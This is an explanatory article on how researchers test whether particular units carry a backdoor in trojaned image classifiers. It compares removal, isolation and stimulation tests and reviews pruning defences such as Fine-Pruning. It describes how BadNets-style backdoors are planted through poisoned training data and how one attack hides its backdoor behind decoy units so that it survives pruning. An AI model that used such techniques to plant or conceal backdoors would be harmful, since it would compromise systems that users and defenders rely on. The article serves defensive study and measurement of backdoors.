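# Necessity and sufficiency in ablation and stimulation studies of backdoor units

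## Backdoor units, the two claims, and the three experiments that test them

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has built into an image classifier. Whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, the trigger, the network gives it a label the attacker chose, the target label, whatever else the picture shows. A network with a backdoor is called a trojaned network. It performs like any other classifier on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary testing gives little sign of the backdoor.

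Researchers studying trojaned networks often report that a few internal units carry the backdoor. This can mean that removing those units makes the attack fail. It can also mean that activating them without a trigger in the picture is enough to produce the target label. Different experiments test these two claims. The worked example below shows that a single network can need fourteen units for one claim and seven for the other.

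### Backdoors, units and success rates

*Neural Cleanse*, a paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues on detecting and removing backdoors, describes a simple way to plant one, which Gu and colleagues introduced as BadNets. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on a random subset of the training images, and changes those images' labels to the target. In the paper's example, the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner and the target label is 4. After training on the mixture of altered and unaltered images, the network labels any input with the square as a 4 and still recognises inputs without it correctly.

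Wang and colleagues give a formula for stamping the trigger onto each pixel: new value = (1 − m) × old value + m × trigger value, where the mask m gives the trigger's strength at that position. The trigger replaces the picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. A trigger therefore hides a little of the image as well as adding to it, which can weaken the evidence for the true label.

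A backdoor trigger works on pictures of every class, whereas an adversarial example, a small change computed to fool an unmodified network on one particular image, generally does nothing on other images. Something inside the trojaned network must therefore respond to the trigger in much the same way across all those pictures, which is a good reason to look for the units responsible. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which scans networks for backdoors by stimulating single neurons, even calls the compromise of some inner neurons the essence of trojaning.

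In these experiments, a unit is one convolutional channel or one neuron in a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum, and a function then usually sets negative sums to zero. The grid of numbers produced by one filter is a channel, and the numbers are its activations. A neuron in a fully connected layer has a single activation for each picture. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a stand-in value before it reaches the next layer. For a channel, this means replacing the whole grid. The simplest stand-in is zero (zero ablation), and a common alternative is the unit's average activation over a stated set of inputs (mean ablation). The examples in this section use zero ablation.

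Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs from non-target classes that the network assigns to the target label when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. These match the two conditions Liu and colleagues set for a successfully trojaned network: a high probability that any input stamped with the trigger receives the target label, and at most a trivial loss of accuracy on benign inputs.

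Published attack success rates do not always use the same definition. Wang and colleagues describe attack success as the percentage of triggered inputs that the network misclassifies, and they cite a rate above 99% for BadNets on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The definitions give nearly the same rate while a backdoor is intact, but they can give different rates after an ablation, because a damaged network may misclassify a triggered 7 as a 1, which is an error but not a success for an attacker who wanted a 4.

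Leaving out pictures from the target class also matters. They make up a tenth of a test set with ten equally common classes, so counting them would give a network with no backdoor left a "success rate" of about 10%.

### Two counterfactual claims

Both claims concern what would have happened under other circumstances. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, a critique of the way neuroscientists reason about brain circuits, gives the general forms. Necessity: had the activity not occurred, the behaviour would not have occurred. Sufficiency: were the activity to occur, the behaviour would occur as well. For a set of units S in a trojaned network they become:

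- **Necessity.** Take a triggered picture that the network assigns to the target label. Had the units in S not been active, the network would have given some other label.
- **Sufficiency.** Take a clean picture that the network labels correctly. Had the units in S been active, the network would have given the target label.

Two units are enough to show that neither claim implies the other. Suppose units A and B each have activation 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Each adds its activation to the target label's score, and the network outputs the label with the higher score. If the rest of the network gives the true label a score of 1.5, one unit alone raises the target label's score only to 1, which is too low, but both together raise it to 2, and the network outputs the target label. This makes A and B an AND pair. If the true label's score is instead 0.5, either unit alone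 is enough, and they are an OR pair.

| | Remove A, trigger present | Remove A and B, trigger present | Activate A, no trigger | Activate A and B, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND pair | attack fails | attack fails | true label stays | target label appears |
| OR pair | attack succeeds | attack fails | target label appears | target label appears |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND pair, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR pair. In the OR pair, B alone can produce the target label. This is the smallest case of redundancy, in which several units or groups of units can each produce the target label, so removing one has little effect.

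The units and their connections are the same in both rows of the table. The rows differ only in the competing evidence, which is the activity that supports the true label and that the backdoor has to outweigh. This evidence presumably varies from picture to picture, so the same pair of units can behave as an AND pair on a sharp photograph of a dog and as an OR pair on a blurred one.

Both patterns are familiar in biology. In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) describe genes that are sufficient for a process but not necessary, because redundant genes control the same process. They also describe genes that are necessary but not sufficient, because the process requires several genes together. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives an example from memory research. Several studies had argued that retrieving a memory does not require the dentate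 gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Activating it is nevertheless sufficient for retrieval, which an experimenter who planned only from those studies could have overlooked.

### A necessary set and its members

A set of units is necessary if removing the whole set stops the attack, but the attack may not need every unit in the set. For example, removing both A and B, the units in the OR pair, stops the attack, but removing only one of them does not.

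The two statements can also differ when the removed set includes a bystander, a unit that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Suppose the set contains the AND pair, A and B, and a bystander, C. Removing all three stops the attack, and a careless report would count three backdoor units. Restoring only one unit at a time does not distinguish C from the others, because A and B each need the other and the attack fails whichever unit is restored. Removing each unit alone from the intact network does distinguish C, because removing A or B stops the attack and removing C has no effect.

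For the OR pair, removing a single unit is useless because the attack still works. Restoration is more informative, since bringing back either unit after both have been removed also brings back the attack. This shows that the set {A, B} is minimal, meaning that removing only part of it would not stop the attack. Minimality is the most an experimenter can hope to show about a redundant set, and it does not make any member individually necessary.

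Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity but are less able to resolve it, because they usually silence and activate whole populations of cells. Anderson and Sternberg concede that different neurons within a population may be responsible for the two effects. Some doubt remains even in their most precise example, a single pair of interneurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly. They write that one could argue that activating one cell of the pair is enough to start feeding, while stopping it requires inhibiting both, which would make the cells an OR pair. They recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and also sufficient "as a population". Experimenters can ablate and activate single units in an artificial network, so they have less excuse for leaving the question open.

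### Removal, isolation and stimulation

Three experiments test the two claims. In each, the experimenter chooses a set S of units in one layer, takes test pictures from classes other than the target, and counts how many of the pictures the network assigns the target label.

| Test | Pictures | Units in S | Other units in the layer | Passes when | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | triggered | ablated | intact | few pictures receive the target label | necessity |
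| Isolation | triggered | intact | ablated | most pictures receive the target label | sufficiency without the rest of the layer |
| Stimulation | clean | set to a high activation | intact | most pictures receive the target label | sufficiency against the rest of the layer |

In symbols, let U be all the units of the layer, x a clean picture, T(x) the same picture with the trigger, and t the target label. Write f(x; S := v) for the network's output on x when the experimenter fixes the units in S at the value v. With r as the stand-in value for ablated units and h as the level of stimulation, the three measurements over the test pictures are:

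- removal: the share with f(T(x); S := r) = t
- isolation: the share with f(T(x); U∖S := r) = t, where U∖S is every unit of the layer outside S
- stimulation: the share with f(x; S := h) = t

A removal count is the smallest number of units found to pass the removal test at a stated threshold, such as an attack success rate below 5%. Isolation and stimulation counts are defined the same way, except that the attack success rate must be above a high threshold. A smaller set may exist for any of these counts, because a layer of 512 channels has too many subsets to test them all.

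Units can pass the removal test without being specific to the trigger. Ablating enough of any layer ruins the classifier, which may then stop giving the target label. Anderson and Sternberg discuss a similar problem in biology, a loss of aggression caused by damage to the neurons that move the legs. They distinguish permissive from instructive causes. In a car, fuel is permissive and the accelerator is instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so distinguishing them requires increasing each. More fuel in the tank does not make the car faster, but pressing the accelerator harder does. In a network, measuring clean accuracy after the ablation is a partial check for this problem, and stimulating the units is a stronger one.

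Isolation and stimulation both test sufficiency and are easy to confuse. In an isolation test, the picture contains the trigger and the units in S keep the values it produces, while the ablation silences the rest of the layer, including units that support the true label. In a stimulation test, the trigger is absent and the experimenter supplies the activation, which must outweigh all the activity the picture itself produces. Isolating S is formally the same intervention as removing U∖S, but the criterion is the opposite, since S passes if the attack still works.

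Isolation can be a harder test to pass than stimulation, even though it removes the opposing units. Suppose the next layer produces the target label only when a trigger unit A and a background unit B are active together, and B is active for every picture, with or without the trigger. Stimulating A on a clean picture forces the target label because B is already active, but isolating A fails because the ablation removes B. A set can therefore pass either sufficiency test and fail the other.

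Real networks rarely give the same result for every picture, so the claims become statements about shares. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, defined a probability for each. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* applies his definitions to ecology. With X = 1 when the factor is present, Y = 1 when the outcome occurs, and Y₀ and Y₁ for the outcome without and with the factor:

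- probability of necessary causation: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | Y = 1, X = 1)
- probability of sufficient causation: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | Y = 0, X = 0)

PN is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, in cases where the factor was present and the outcome occurred. PS is the probability that the factor would have produced the outcome, in cases where neither occurred. With the activity of S as the factor, the removal test starts from the first kind of case and the stimulation test from the second. The isolation test estimates neither probability, because it starts with the factor and the outcome both present and removes something other than the factor.

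Suppose removing the units lowers the attack success rate from 98% to 4.9% and never turns a failed attack into a successful one. Then PN is (98 − 4.9)/98 = 0.95, meaning that 95% of the successful attacks depended on the removed units. Researchers can measure this directly in a network by running the same picture with and without the units. An ecologist has to estimate such a figure indirectly, because nobody can rerun the same herd's history without the road or the fire.

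### A network of twenty trigger units

An invented network makes the three counts easy to compare. One layer holds twenty trigger units, each of which adds 1 to the target label's score only when the trigger is present. Other units in the same layer give the true label a score of 6, with or without the trigger. The network outputs the label with the higher score, or the true label if the scores tie. When the trigger is present, the target label wins by 20 to 6.

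*Removal.* Ablating k trigger units lowers the target score to 20 − k. After thirteen removals, the target still wins 7 to 6. The fourteenth produces a tie at 6 and the attack fails, so the removal count is 14.

The stimulation experiment starts with a clean picture, on which the target label scores 0 and the true label scores 6. Setting k trigger units to 1, their natural level when the trigger is present, raises the target's score to k. Six units only tie the target with the true label, so the stimulation count at the natural level is 7.

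In the isolation experiment, the experimenter shows a triggered picture, keeps k trigger units and sets every other unit in the layer to zero. This removes both the other trigger units and the units that give the true label its score of 6. With one trigger unit left, the backdoor label outscores the true label 1 to 0, so the isolation count is 1.

*Stimulation at a higher level.* An experimenter can also drive a unit above any value it reaches naturally. At seven times its natural level, a single trigger unit adds 7 to the target score, which is enough to beat the true label. Beating the true label takes four units at double their natural level, three at triple, and two at quadruple.

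| Test | Target score with k units | True label's score | Smallest k that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 20 − k | 6 | 14 |
| Stimulation, natural level | k | 6 | 7 |
| Stimulation, seven times natural level | 7k | 6 | 1 |
| Isolation | k | 0 | 1 |

All four results are correct and describe the same twenty units. The claim that "one unit is sufficient for the backdoor" could be based on either the isolation test or the strong stimulation. A reader who took it to mean that one unit at its ordinary activity outweighs the evidence in a normal picture would be wrong by a factor of seven.

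Stronger competing evidence lowers the removal count and raises the stimulation count. With n trigger units of weight 1 and a true-label score of c, where c is a whole number smaller than n, the removal count is n − c and the stimulation count at the natural level is c + 1. With 20 units, raising c from 6 to 15 reduces the removal count from 14 to 5 and increases the stimulation count from 7 to 16. When c is 0, removal requires all 20 units and stimulation requires one. The two counts always add up to n + 1 in this network because a removal succeeds exactly when the remaining units are too few to win, and the largest such number is one less than the stimulation count. The AND and OR pairs follow the same rule with n = 2.

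The isolation count is 1 at every value of c, because isolation ablates the units that produce c. If the evidence for the true label had reached the output by a path outside the layer, the ablation would not have removed it, and the isolation count would have been 7, the same as for stimulation.

Removing more units does not always weaken the attack. Ablating fourteen trigger units makes the attack fail. If the units that support the true label are then ablated too, the attack succeeds again, because that label's score drops to 0 and the six remaining trigger units are enough to exceed it. An experimenter who sees the success rate fall and then rise while removing units in a fixed order has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

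Every picture in this network offers the same competing evidence, so the attack success rate stays at 100% through thirteen removals and drops to 0 at the fourteenth. If half the pictures instead gave the true label a score of 6 and the other half a score of 10, ten removals would lower the rate to 50% and fourteen would lower it to 0. Stimulating seven units would convert half of the clean pictures, and stimulating eleven would convert all of them. The counts would then depend on the threshold the experimenter chose. At the strictest thresholds (no success after removal, complete success under stimulation), they would add up to 25 rather than 21.

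### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms come from neuroscience, where researchers have long destroyed or silenced neurons to see what an animal can no longer do, and stimulated them to see what it does. Liu and colleagues named their artificial brain stimulation after electrical brain stimulation, which dates from the nineteenth century.

*The command neuron concept*, an influential 1978 paper by Kupfermann and Weiss, proposed that biologists reserve the term "command neuron" for a cell that is both necessary and sufficient for the start of a given behaviour. The test has three steps. The experimenter first records how the neuron fires while a stimulus evokes the behaviour, then removes the neuron and shows that the stimulus no longer evokes the behaviour, and finally fires the neuron in its normal pattern and shows that the complete behaviour follows. The recording comes first because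 it establishes the normal pattern needed for the last step. By this standard, driving one unit to seven times its natural level would not establish sufficiency.

Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a command system, a group of neurons that pass both tests together though none passes alone. Its members may be command elements, which evoke part of the behaviour when fired normally, or modulatory elements, which evoke nothing alone but alter what other members do.

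In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall that their idea of a modulatory cell came from studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal command neuron. Stimulating it never evoked a behavioural response, but changed activity already under way and had little or no effect otherwise. Other investigators had meanwhile reported that the corresponding cells in related molluscs did evoke behaviour, and some called them command neurons. A unit in a network could similarly scale the effect of the trigger units without ever producing the target label, and stimulating that unit alone would not reveal this role.

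The phrase "necessary and sufficient" spread well beyond command neurons. Nature (2018) put its use at some 3,500 scientific papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, in a piece prompted by Yoshihara and Yoshihara's (2018) criticism of the phrase, *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*. In formal logic the phrase states an equivalence. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square. Experiments that silence and activate neurons do not establish such an equivalence. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that careless use of the phrase has discredited command neurons and other potentially important cells, and has distorted the interpretation of optogenetics, the control of chosen neurons with light. They recommend replacing it with "indispensable and inducing" or, better still, spelling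 out the limits of what an experiment suggests. According to a blog post by Neurocritic (2018), *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, they accept only three cells as true command neurons, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

Anderson and Sternberg answer that geneticists use the phrase "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two different manipulations and never meant it as a definition. They seem to be right about the wording, since no one who reads that a unit is sufficient for a backdoor thinks the unit would work outside the network. But the shorthand causes problems when the two manipulations involve different sets of units, or the same set at different levels of activity. Anderson and Sternberg recommend qualifying the phrase when applying it to populations.

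Gomez-Marin objects to the inference as well as the wording. Activating a circuit may be enough for an experimenter to evoke a behaviour, but this does not show that the behaviour requires nothing else, because the result depends on conditions that the experiment held fixed, often without anyone listing them. He calls such sufficiency relative and such necessity contingent. He adds that redundancy and compensation, in which the rest of the system counteracts the intervention, can produce misleading results in either direction. The result for the twenty-unit network does depend on such a condition, since the stimulation count of 7 holds only for a true-label score of 6. He also concludes that this kind of intervention explains little about behaviour. That conclusion has less force for a backdoor, because the behaviour to be explained is a single label, the attacker's rule is simple, and the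 experimenter can list the conditions and vary them one by one.

Philosophers had described this kind of contingent cause before the dispute in neuroscience. In 1965, J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* defines this as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. A short circuit that burns down a house is an example. It was insufficient alone because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. It was a necessary part of that combination because the other circumstances would not have started a fire without it. The combination as a whole was unnecessary because the house could have caught fire in some other way.

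*INUS Conditions and Justification* applies the idea to a test of six questions in which five right answers show mastery. Of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, seven show mastery: six with exactly five right answers and one with all six. A pupil can miss any one question and still show mastery, but in a pattern with exactly five right answers, changing any of them to a wrong answer would leave too few.

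Any seven of the twenty trigger units are enough to produce the target label when active at their natural level. There are 77,520 such sets of seven, and each unit belongs to 27,132 of them. When only those seven are active, each is necessary, because the other six only bring the target label to a tie with the true label. When the trigger is in the picture, however, all twenty units are active, thirteen more than the target label needs. Removing any one of them then does not change the label, so an experimenter who ablated the units one at a time would find no backdoor units.

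## Removing units and counting how many must go

Ablating a single unit can miss a redundant backdoor, so experimenters usually ablate units cumulatively, keeping each ablation in place as they add the next. They then plot attack success against the number of units removed.

### The procedure

1. Choose one layer. The count will apply to that layer only.
2. Rank the layer's units in the order in which they will go, using different pictures from those in the test.
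3. Fix the threshold before seeing any curve, for example an attack success rate below 5% with a loss of at most four points of clean accuracy.
4. Ablate the first unit in the ranking, then the first two, then the first three, without retraining the network. Measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy each time.
5. Plot both against the number of ablated units. The removal count is the number at which the curves first meet the threshold.
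6. Ablate random sets of the same size from the same layer and compare.

The number of units that must be removed can depend heavily on the layer. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, trojaned a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output. Pruning two of its 48 convolutional units cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43%. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer left the rate at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Both results meet a 5% threshold, but neither is necessarily the smallest count that does, because the method picks out a group of suspect units and does not search for the fewest.

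Researchers have to set the threshold first because a removal curve has many possible stopping points and may not fall steadily. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, saw attack success drop to nearly 0 as they pruned more channels, then rise to 100% for some attacks once they had pruned almost all of them. A network pruned that heavily probably gives one label to nearly every picture, and if that label is the target, the attack appears to work perfectly. Researchers can identify such cases by checking the clean accuracy curve.

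Removing random sets of units shows how much of the effect comes from damage alone. If removing 50 random units stops the attack as well as removing the 50 highest-ranked ones, the ranking has not identified units that are special to the backdoor. This could happen even with a ranking that sounds sensible. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared established methods for shrinking ordinary networks with a simple random search. The random search did quite well, and no way of scoring a channel's importance was clearly best.

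A second control is a network trained without the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measured attack success on the trojaned network and on a matching clean one, using the same triggered pictures. The clean network's rate is a floor for the attack success that should remain after the backdoor is removed. If the clean network gives the target label to 3% of triggered pictures through ordinary error, removing the backdoor alone would not be enough to reach a threshold of 1%.

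### How the ranking sets the count

Suppose the twenty trigger units from the earlier example are in a layer of 100. Sixty of the other units are idle, meaning they are never active on any picture. The remaining twenty support the ten clean classes, two per class, and each adds 3 to its class's score. The true label therefore scores 6, as before, and the attack fails once fourteen trigger units are removed.

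| Ranking | Units removed when the attack fails | Idle units among them |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger units first | 14 | 0 |
| Least active on clean pictures first, idle and trigger units mixed at random | 54 on average | 40 on average |
| Least active on clean pictures first, all idle units ahead of the trigger units | 74 | 60 |

The second and third rows use the same criterion. Idle units and trigger units both have an activation of exactly zero on clean pictures, so the criterion cannot separate them, and their order depends on something arbitrary, such as the channels' numbering. Twenty trigger units in random positions divide the sixty idle ones into 21 gaps, each holding 60/21 idle units on average. Fourteen of those gaps come before the fourteenth trigger unit, so reaching it takes an average of 40 idle units and 14 trigger units, or 54 in total. The standard deviation is about 7, so two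 experimenters who break the ties differently could easily report 47 and 61 for the same network.

Clean accuracy does not reveal that this ranking's count is almost four times too high, because none of its first eighty units has any effect on a clean picture. The random control does show that the ranking is far better than chance. Removing 54 random units from the whole layer stops the attack only about 2% of the time, since it takes away the trigger units and the true label's support in roughly equal proportion.

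A second pass corrects this. Once the attack has failed, the experimenter restores the ablated units one by one, leaving each in place if the attack still fails and ablating it again if the attack returns. In this network, the pass restores every idle unit and leaves exactly fourteen trigger units ablated, whichever of the three rankings the experimenter started with. In a real network, the result may depend on the order of restoration, so the pass yields a minimal set that may not be the smallest one.

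A better ranking is available to anyone who has the trigger. Zheng and colleagues define the trigger-activated change of channel k as the average, over a set of pictures, of the difference the trigger makes to the channel's activations:

TAC(k) = average over x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖₂

Here F_k(x) is the grid of activations in channel k, and T(x) is the triggered picture, as before. Ranking units by this measure would put the trigger units first in the example. Zheng and colleagues point out that a defender cannot normally compute the measure, because the defender does not know the trigger, but an experimenter studying a known backdoor can. The measure ignores whether the trigger raises or lowers a unit's activation, so a unit that the trigger silences also scores high, and setting that unit to zero reproduces the trigger's effect on it.

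Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, score a filter by how much pruning it alone raises the network's loss on triggered pictures and, separately, on clean ones. Loss is graded, so it can change even when the label does not. In the invented layer, removing one of the twenty trigger units narrows the target label's lead from 14 to 13, which raises the loss slightly although the attack still succeeds. In trojaned 18-layer networks, Li, Jiang and Yi found filters whose removal raised only the backdoor loss, filters whose removal raised only the clean loss, "hybrid" filters whose removal raised both, and redundant filters whose removal barely affected either. The invented layer has no hybrid units. In a network that has them, it may be impossible to stop the attack without losing some clean accuracy.

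Defenders have to rank units without the trigger, and their rankings differ widely. Zheng and colleagues estimate from the weights alone how strongly each channel can react to a small change in its input, and prune channels whose estimates lie more than a set number of standard deviations above the layer's mean. Wu and Wang alter every unit's weights and biases by small proportions, in whatever direction most harms performance on clean pictures, and prune the most sensitive units. They report that such alterations tend to push a trojaned network towards the target label even without a trigger.

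Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, instead pruned the units with the highest peak activation in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier, after observing that the trigger raised those peaks. Attack success fell only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. A lower cut-off removed more units and reduced attack success to 42.99%, but clean accuracy dropped to 91.38%. Neither cut-off brought attack success down to 5%, so the experiment gives no removal count at that threshold. This does not show that the backdoor occupied the whole layer.

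Even with a single method, pruning more units can leave a backdoor more effective. Against a backdoor whose trigger is a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, Wu and Wang pruned 233 of the 4,810 units in an 18-layer network and reduced attack success to 0.46%. When they used more steps to search for sensitive units, they pruned 296 units, but attack success was still 31.34%. They explain that the stronger search made too many units look suspicious. The larger set evidently missed some units that mattered to the backdoor.

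### Fine-Pruning and the 68 to 82 per cent

The best-known removal curves come from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*. Their defence starts from an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activate neurons which are otherwise dormant. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records each unit's average activation, and prunes units from the least active upwards until clean accuracy drops too far. They applied it only to the last convolutional layer, in three networks:

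- **Face recognition.** A particular pair of sunglasses makes the network identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person.
- **Speech recognition.** A noise pattern added to a recording of a spoken digit makes the network report the next digit, so the wrong label depends on the input.
- **Traffic signs.** A Post-it note on a sign makes the network put it in either of the two wrong categories.

Only the face attack has a single target label. For traffic signs, any misclassification counts as a success, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg define the attack success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. Clean accuracy was 85%, so their starting success rate of 99.2% means that the network classified fewer than 1% of triggered signs correctly.

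All three success-rate curves stayed high until the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the units in the layer, then dropped sharply, while clean accuracy remained close to its original level. When pruning stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the success rates were 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs, so only the face network would fall below a 5% threshold.

The point at which the attack weakens in these curves depends mainly on how many unused units are pruned before the backdoor units, so a drop at about three-quarters of a layer does not mean that the backdoor occupies that much of it. Liu and colleagues describe three phases: pruning first removes units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, then units that only the trigger activates, and finally units that clean inputs use. The attack cannot weaken until the first phase is over. The invented layer,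 whose idle units are pruned first, loses its backdoor at 74%, inside the range Liu and colleagues found, although only twenty of its hundred units have anything to do with the trigger and only fourteen of those have to be removed.

A second experiment in the same paper shows this on real networks, using an attack designed to evade pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant units, trains the small remaining network on poisoned data, and then restores the pruned units as decoys, with their biases lowered so that they stay dormant. In the resulting face network, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, so the backdoor was confined to roughly a sixth of the layer. Yet the attack still worked after the decoys were pruned, and it weakened only when clean accuracy was already below 23%. Judged by its removal curve,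 this backdoor would seem to need even more units than the ordinary one.

### Pruning followed by retraining

The full defence has a second stage, fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the pruned network further on clean data. This improves the defence but spoils it as a removal test, because the surviving units no longer have the weights they had before. Liu and colleagues report enough results to separate the two stages for their ordinary attacks:

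| Attack | Success with no defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic sign | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone eliminated the face backdoor without removing a single unit. Someone who saw only the last column would credit the pruned units with an effect that fine-tuning could have produced alone. The paper argues that fine-tuning should leave backdoor units unchanged because units dormant on clean data receive no updates. That argument fits the traffic-sign network much better than the face network.

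*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020), which shares an author with *Fine-Pruning*, tested whether the defence depended on how the attacker had trained the network. Veldanda and Garg retrained networks with the sunglasses backdoor, varying choices such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser. In some versions, clean inputs also activated the backdoor units, so ranking units by inactivity no longer put them near the front. The table gives some of the results for the full defence, including fine-tuning.

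| Trigger or attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.98% | 95.97% | 97.89% | 97.18% |
| Lipstick | 91.51% | 90.53% | 97.19% | 97.86% |
| Post-it note | 99.82% | 99.69% | 95.46% | 94.58% |
| Yellow triangle with red square | 99.9% | 99.62% | 87.71% | 88.26% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% | 14.68% | 89.02% | 99.13% |

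Veldanda and Garg set a generous target of 20% attack success. Only the clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, fell below it. That network's clean accuracy also rose by ten points. Pruning is unlikely to have caused such a gain, so fine-tuning must have changed the network considerably, and it may have reduced attack success more than removing the units did.

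The failures are ambiguous too. Pruning may never have reached the units the backdoor needed, which is Veldanda and Garg's explanation for the sunglasses network. But fine-tuning can also restore a backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) pruned units according to an estimate of the trigger-activated change and compared the networks with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often revived the attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the success rate returned to 100%. Retraining can thus lower or raise the success rate, so a rate measured afterward may not show the effect of removing the units.

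The retraining study establishes that researchers can infer little about one trojaned network from the units found in another, even when the two have the same trigger, the same target and nearly the same accuracy. The attacker's ordinary training choices determine whether the backdoor has its own units. A general claim about a kind of attack therefore requires repeating the removal experiment on several independently trained networks.

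### What pruning does to a unit

Papers use "pruning" for several different operations, and some of them leave the unit switched on. A convolutional channel in a modern network typically computes

activation = max(0, γ(z − μ)/σ + β)

where z is the filter's weighted sum. The rest of the formula is batch normalisation, which standardises z using a mean μ and standard deviation σ recorded during training, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. A network without batch normalisation simply adds a learned bias b to z. What the next layer receives from a "pruned" unit depends on which of these numbers the experimenter sets to zero.

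| Set to zero | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| The activation itself | 0 |
| The filter's weights, with a bias b kept | max(0, b) |
| The filter's weights, with batch normalisation kept | max(0, β − γμ/σ) |
| The scale γ, with the shift β kept | max(0, β) |
| The scale γ and the shift β | 0 |

For example, a trigger unit might have μ = −2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = −1. On a typical clean picture z is −2, so the formula gives −1 before the cut-off at zero and the unit is silent. Setting the filter's weights to zero, which is meant to remove the unit, makes z equal to 0 and the unit's output equal to 1 on every picture. Setting the scale γ to zero instead gives −1 before the cut-off, so the unit is silent on every picture.

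Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg avoid the problem by defining pruning a neuron as removing one of the layer's output channels. This deletes the neuron's bias along with its weights and has the same effect on the next layer as zero ablation.

Wu and Wang instead set a pruned unit's weights to zero but always keep its bias, to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. They note that the following layer can absorb the constant. In networks with batch normalisation, they apply corresponding masks to its parameters, which suggests that they set the scale to zero and keep the shift. Their results on 18-layer networks may therefore describe units fixed at a constant value, which is zero only where the shift is zero or negative.

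Zheng and colleagues define pruning as multiplying a channel's weights by zero, and they treat a convolution and its batch normalisation as one linear operation. They do not say in this definition what happens to the combined operation's bias. If the bias survives, it equals β − γμ/σ, the constant in the third row of the table. Li and colleagues also set a filter's weights to zero, and state that this removes the corresponding output, which is true only if nothing is added afterwards. According to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), most pruning approaches do not in practice apply masks directly to the model's parameters, so a paper's formula may not match its code. The surest check is to run a few different images through the pruned network and look at the unit's output.

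A surviving constant can change the removal count. Suppose each "removed" trigger unit in the twenty-unit network still emits e, where 1 is its normal level when the trigger is present. After k removals, the target label scores 20 − (1 − e)k, and the attack fails once this is no more than 6. The count is therefore 14/(1 − e), rounded up:

- With e = 0, it is 14.
- With e = 0.2, it is 18.
- With e = 0.3, it is 20, which is every trigger unit there is.
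- Above 0.3, the attack survives the "removal" of all twenty.

An experimenter in the last case would conclude that the backdoor must be elsewhere. Keeping a constant can still be reasonable because later layers may rely on a unit's usual output, which is also the reason for mean ablation. But the experimenter should choose the constant and report it.

### Removal curves from recent studies

Newer methods of ranking units have reduced the number that must be removed. Liu and colleagues had to prune more than two-thirds of a layer. Wu and Wang's curves for BadNets on an 18-layer network show the attack's success rate falling to a low level after about 5% of all units, or some 240, are pruned, with no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues pruned exactly 30 units from each network. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of BadNets on an 18-layer network from 100% to 0.47%.

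These studies trained different networks and pruned different layers, so their counts are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues fixed the number of removals at 30 in advance, so their result shows only that at most 30 are needed for that network, pruning method and 5% threshold. Removing the first 30 units in this ranking was not enough for the networks attacked with DFST and LIRA, which were designed to be harder to remove and still succeeded 20.40% and 9.72% of the time.

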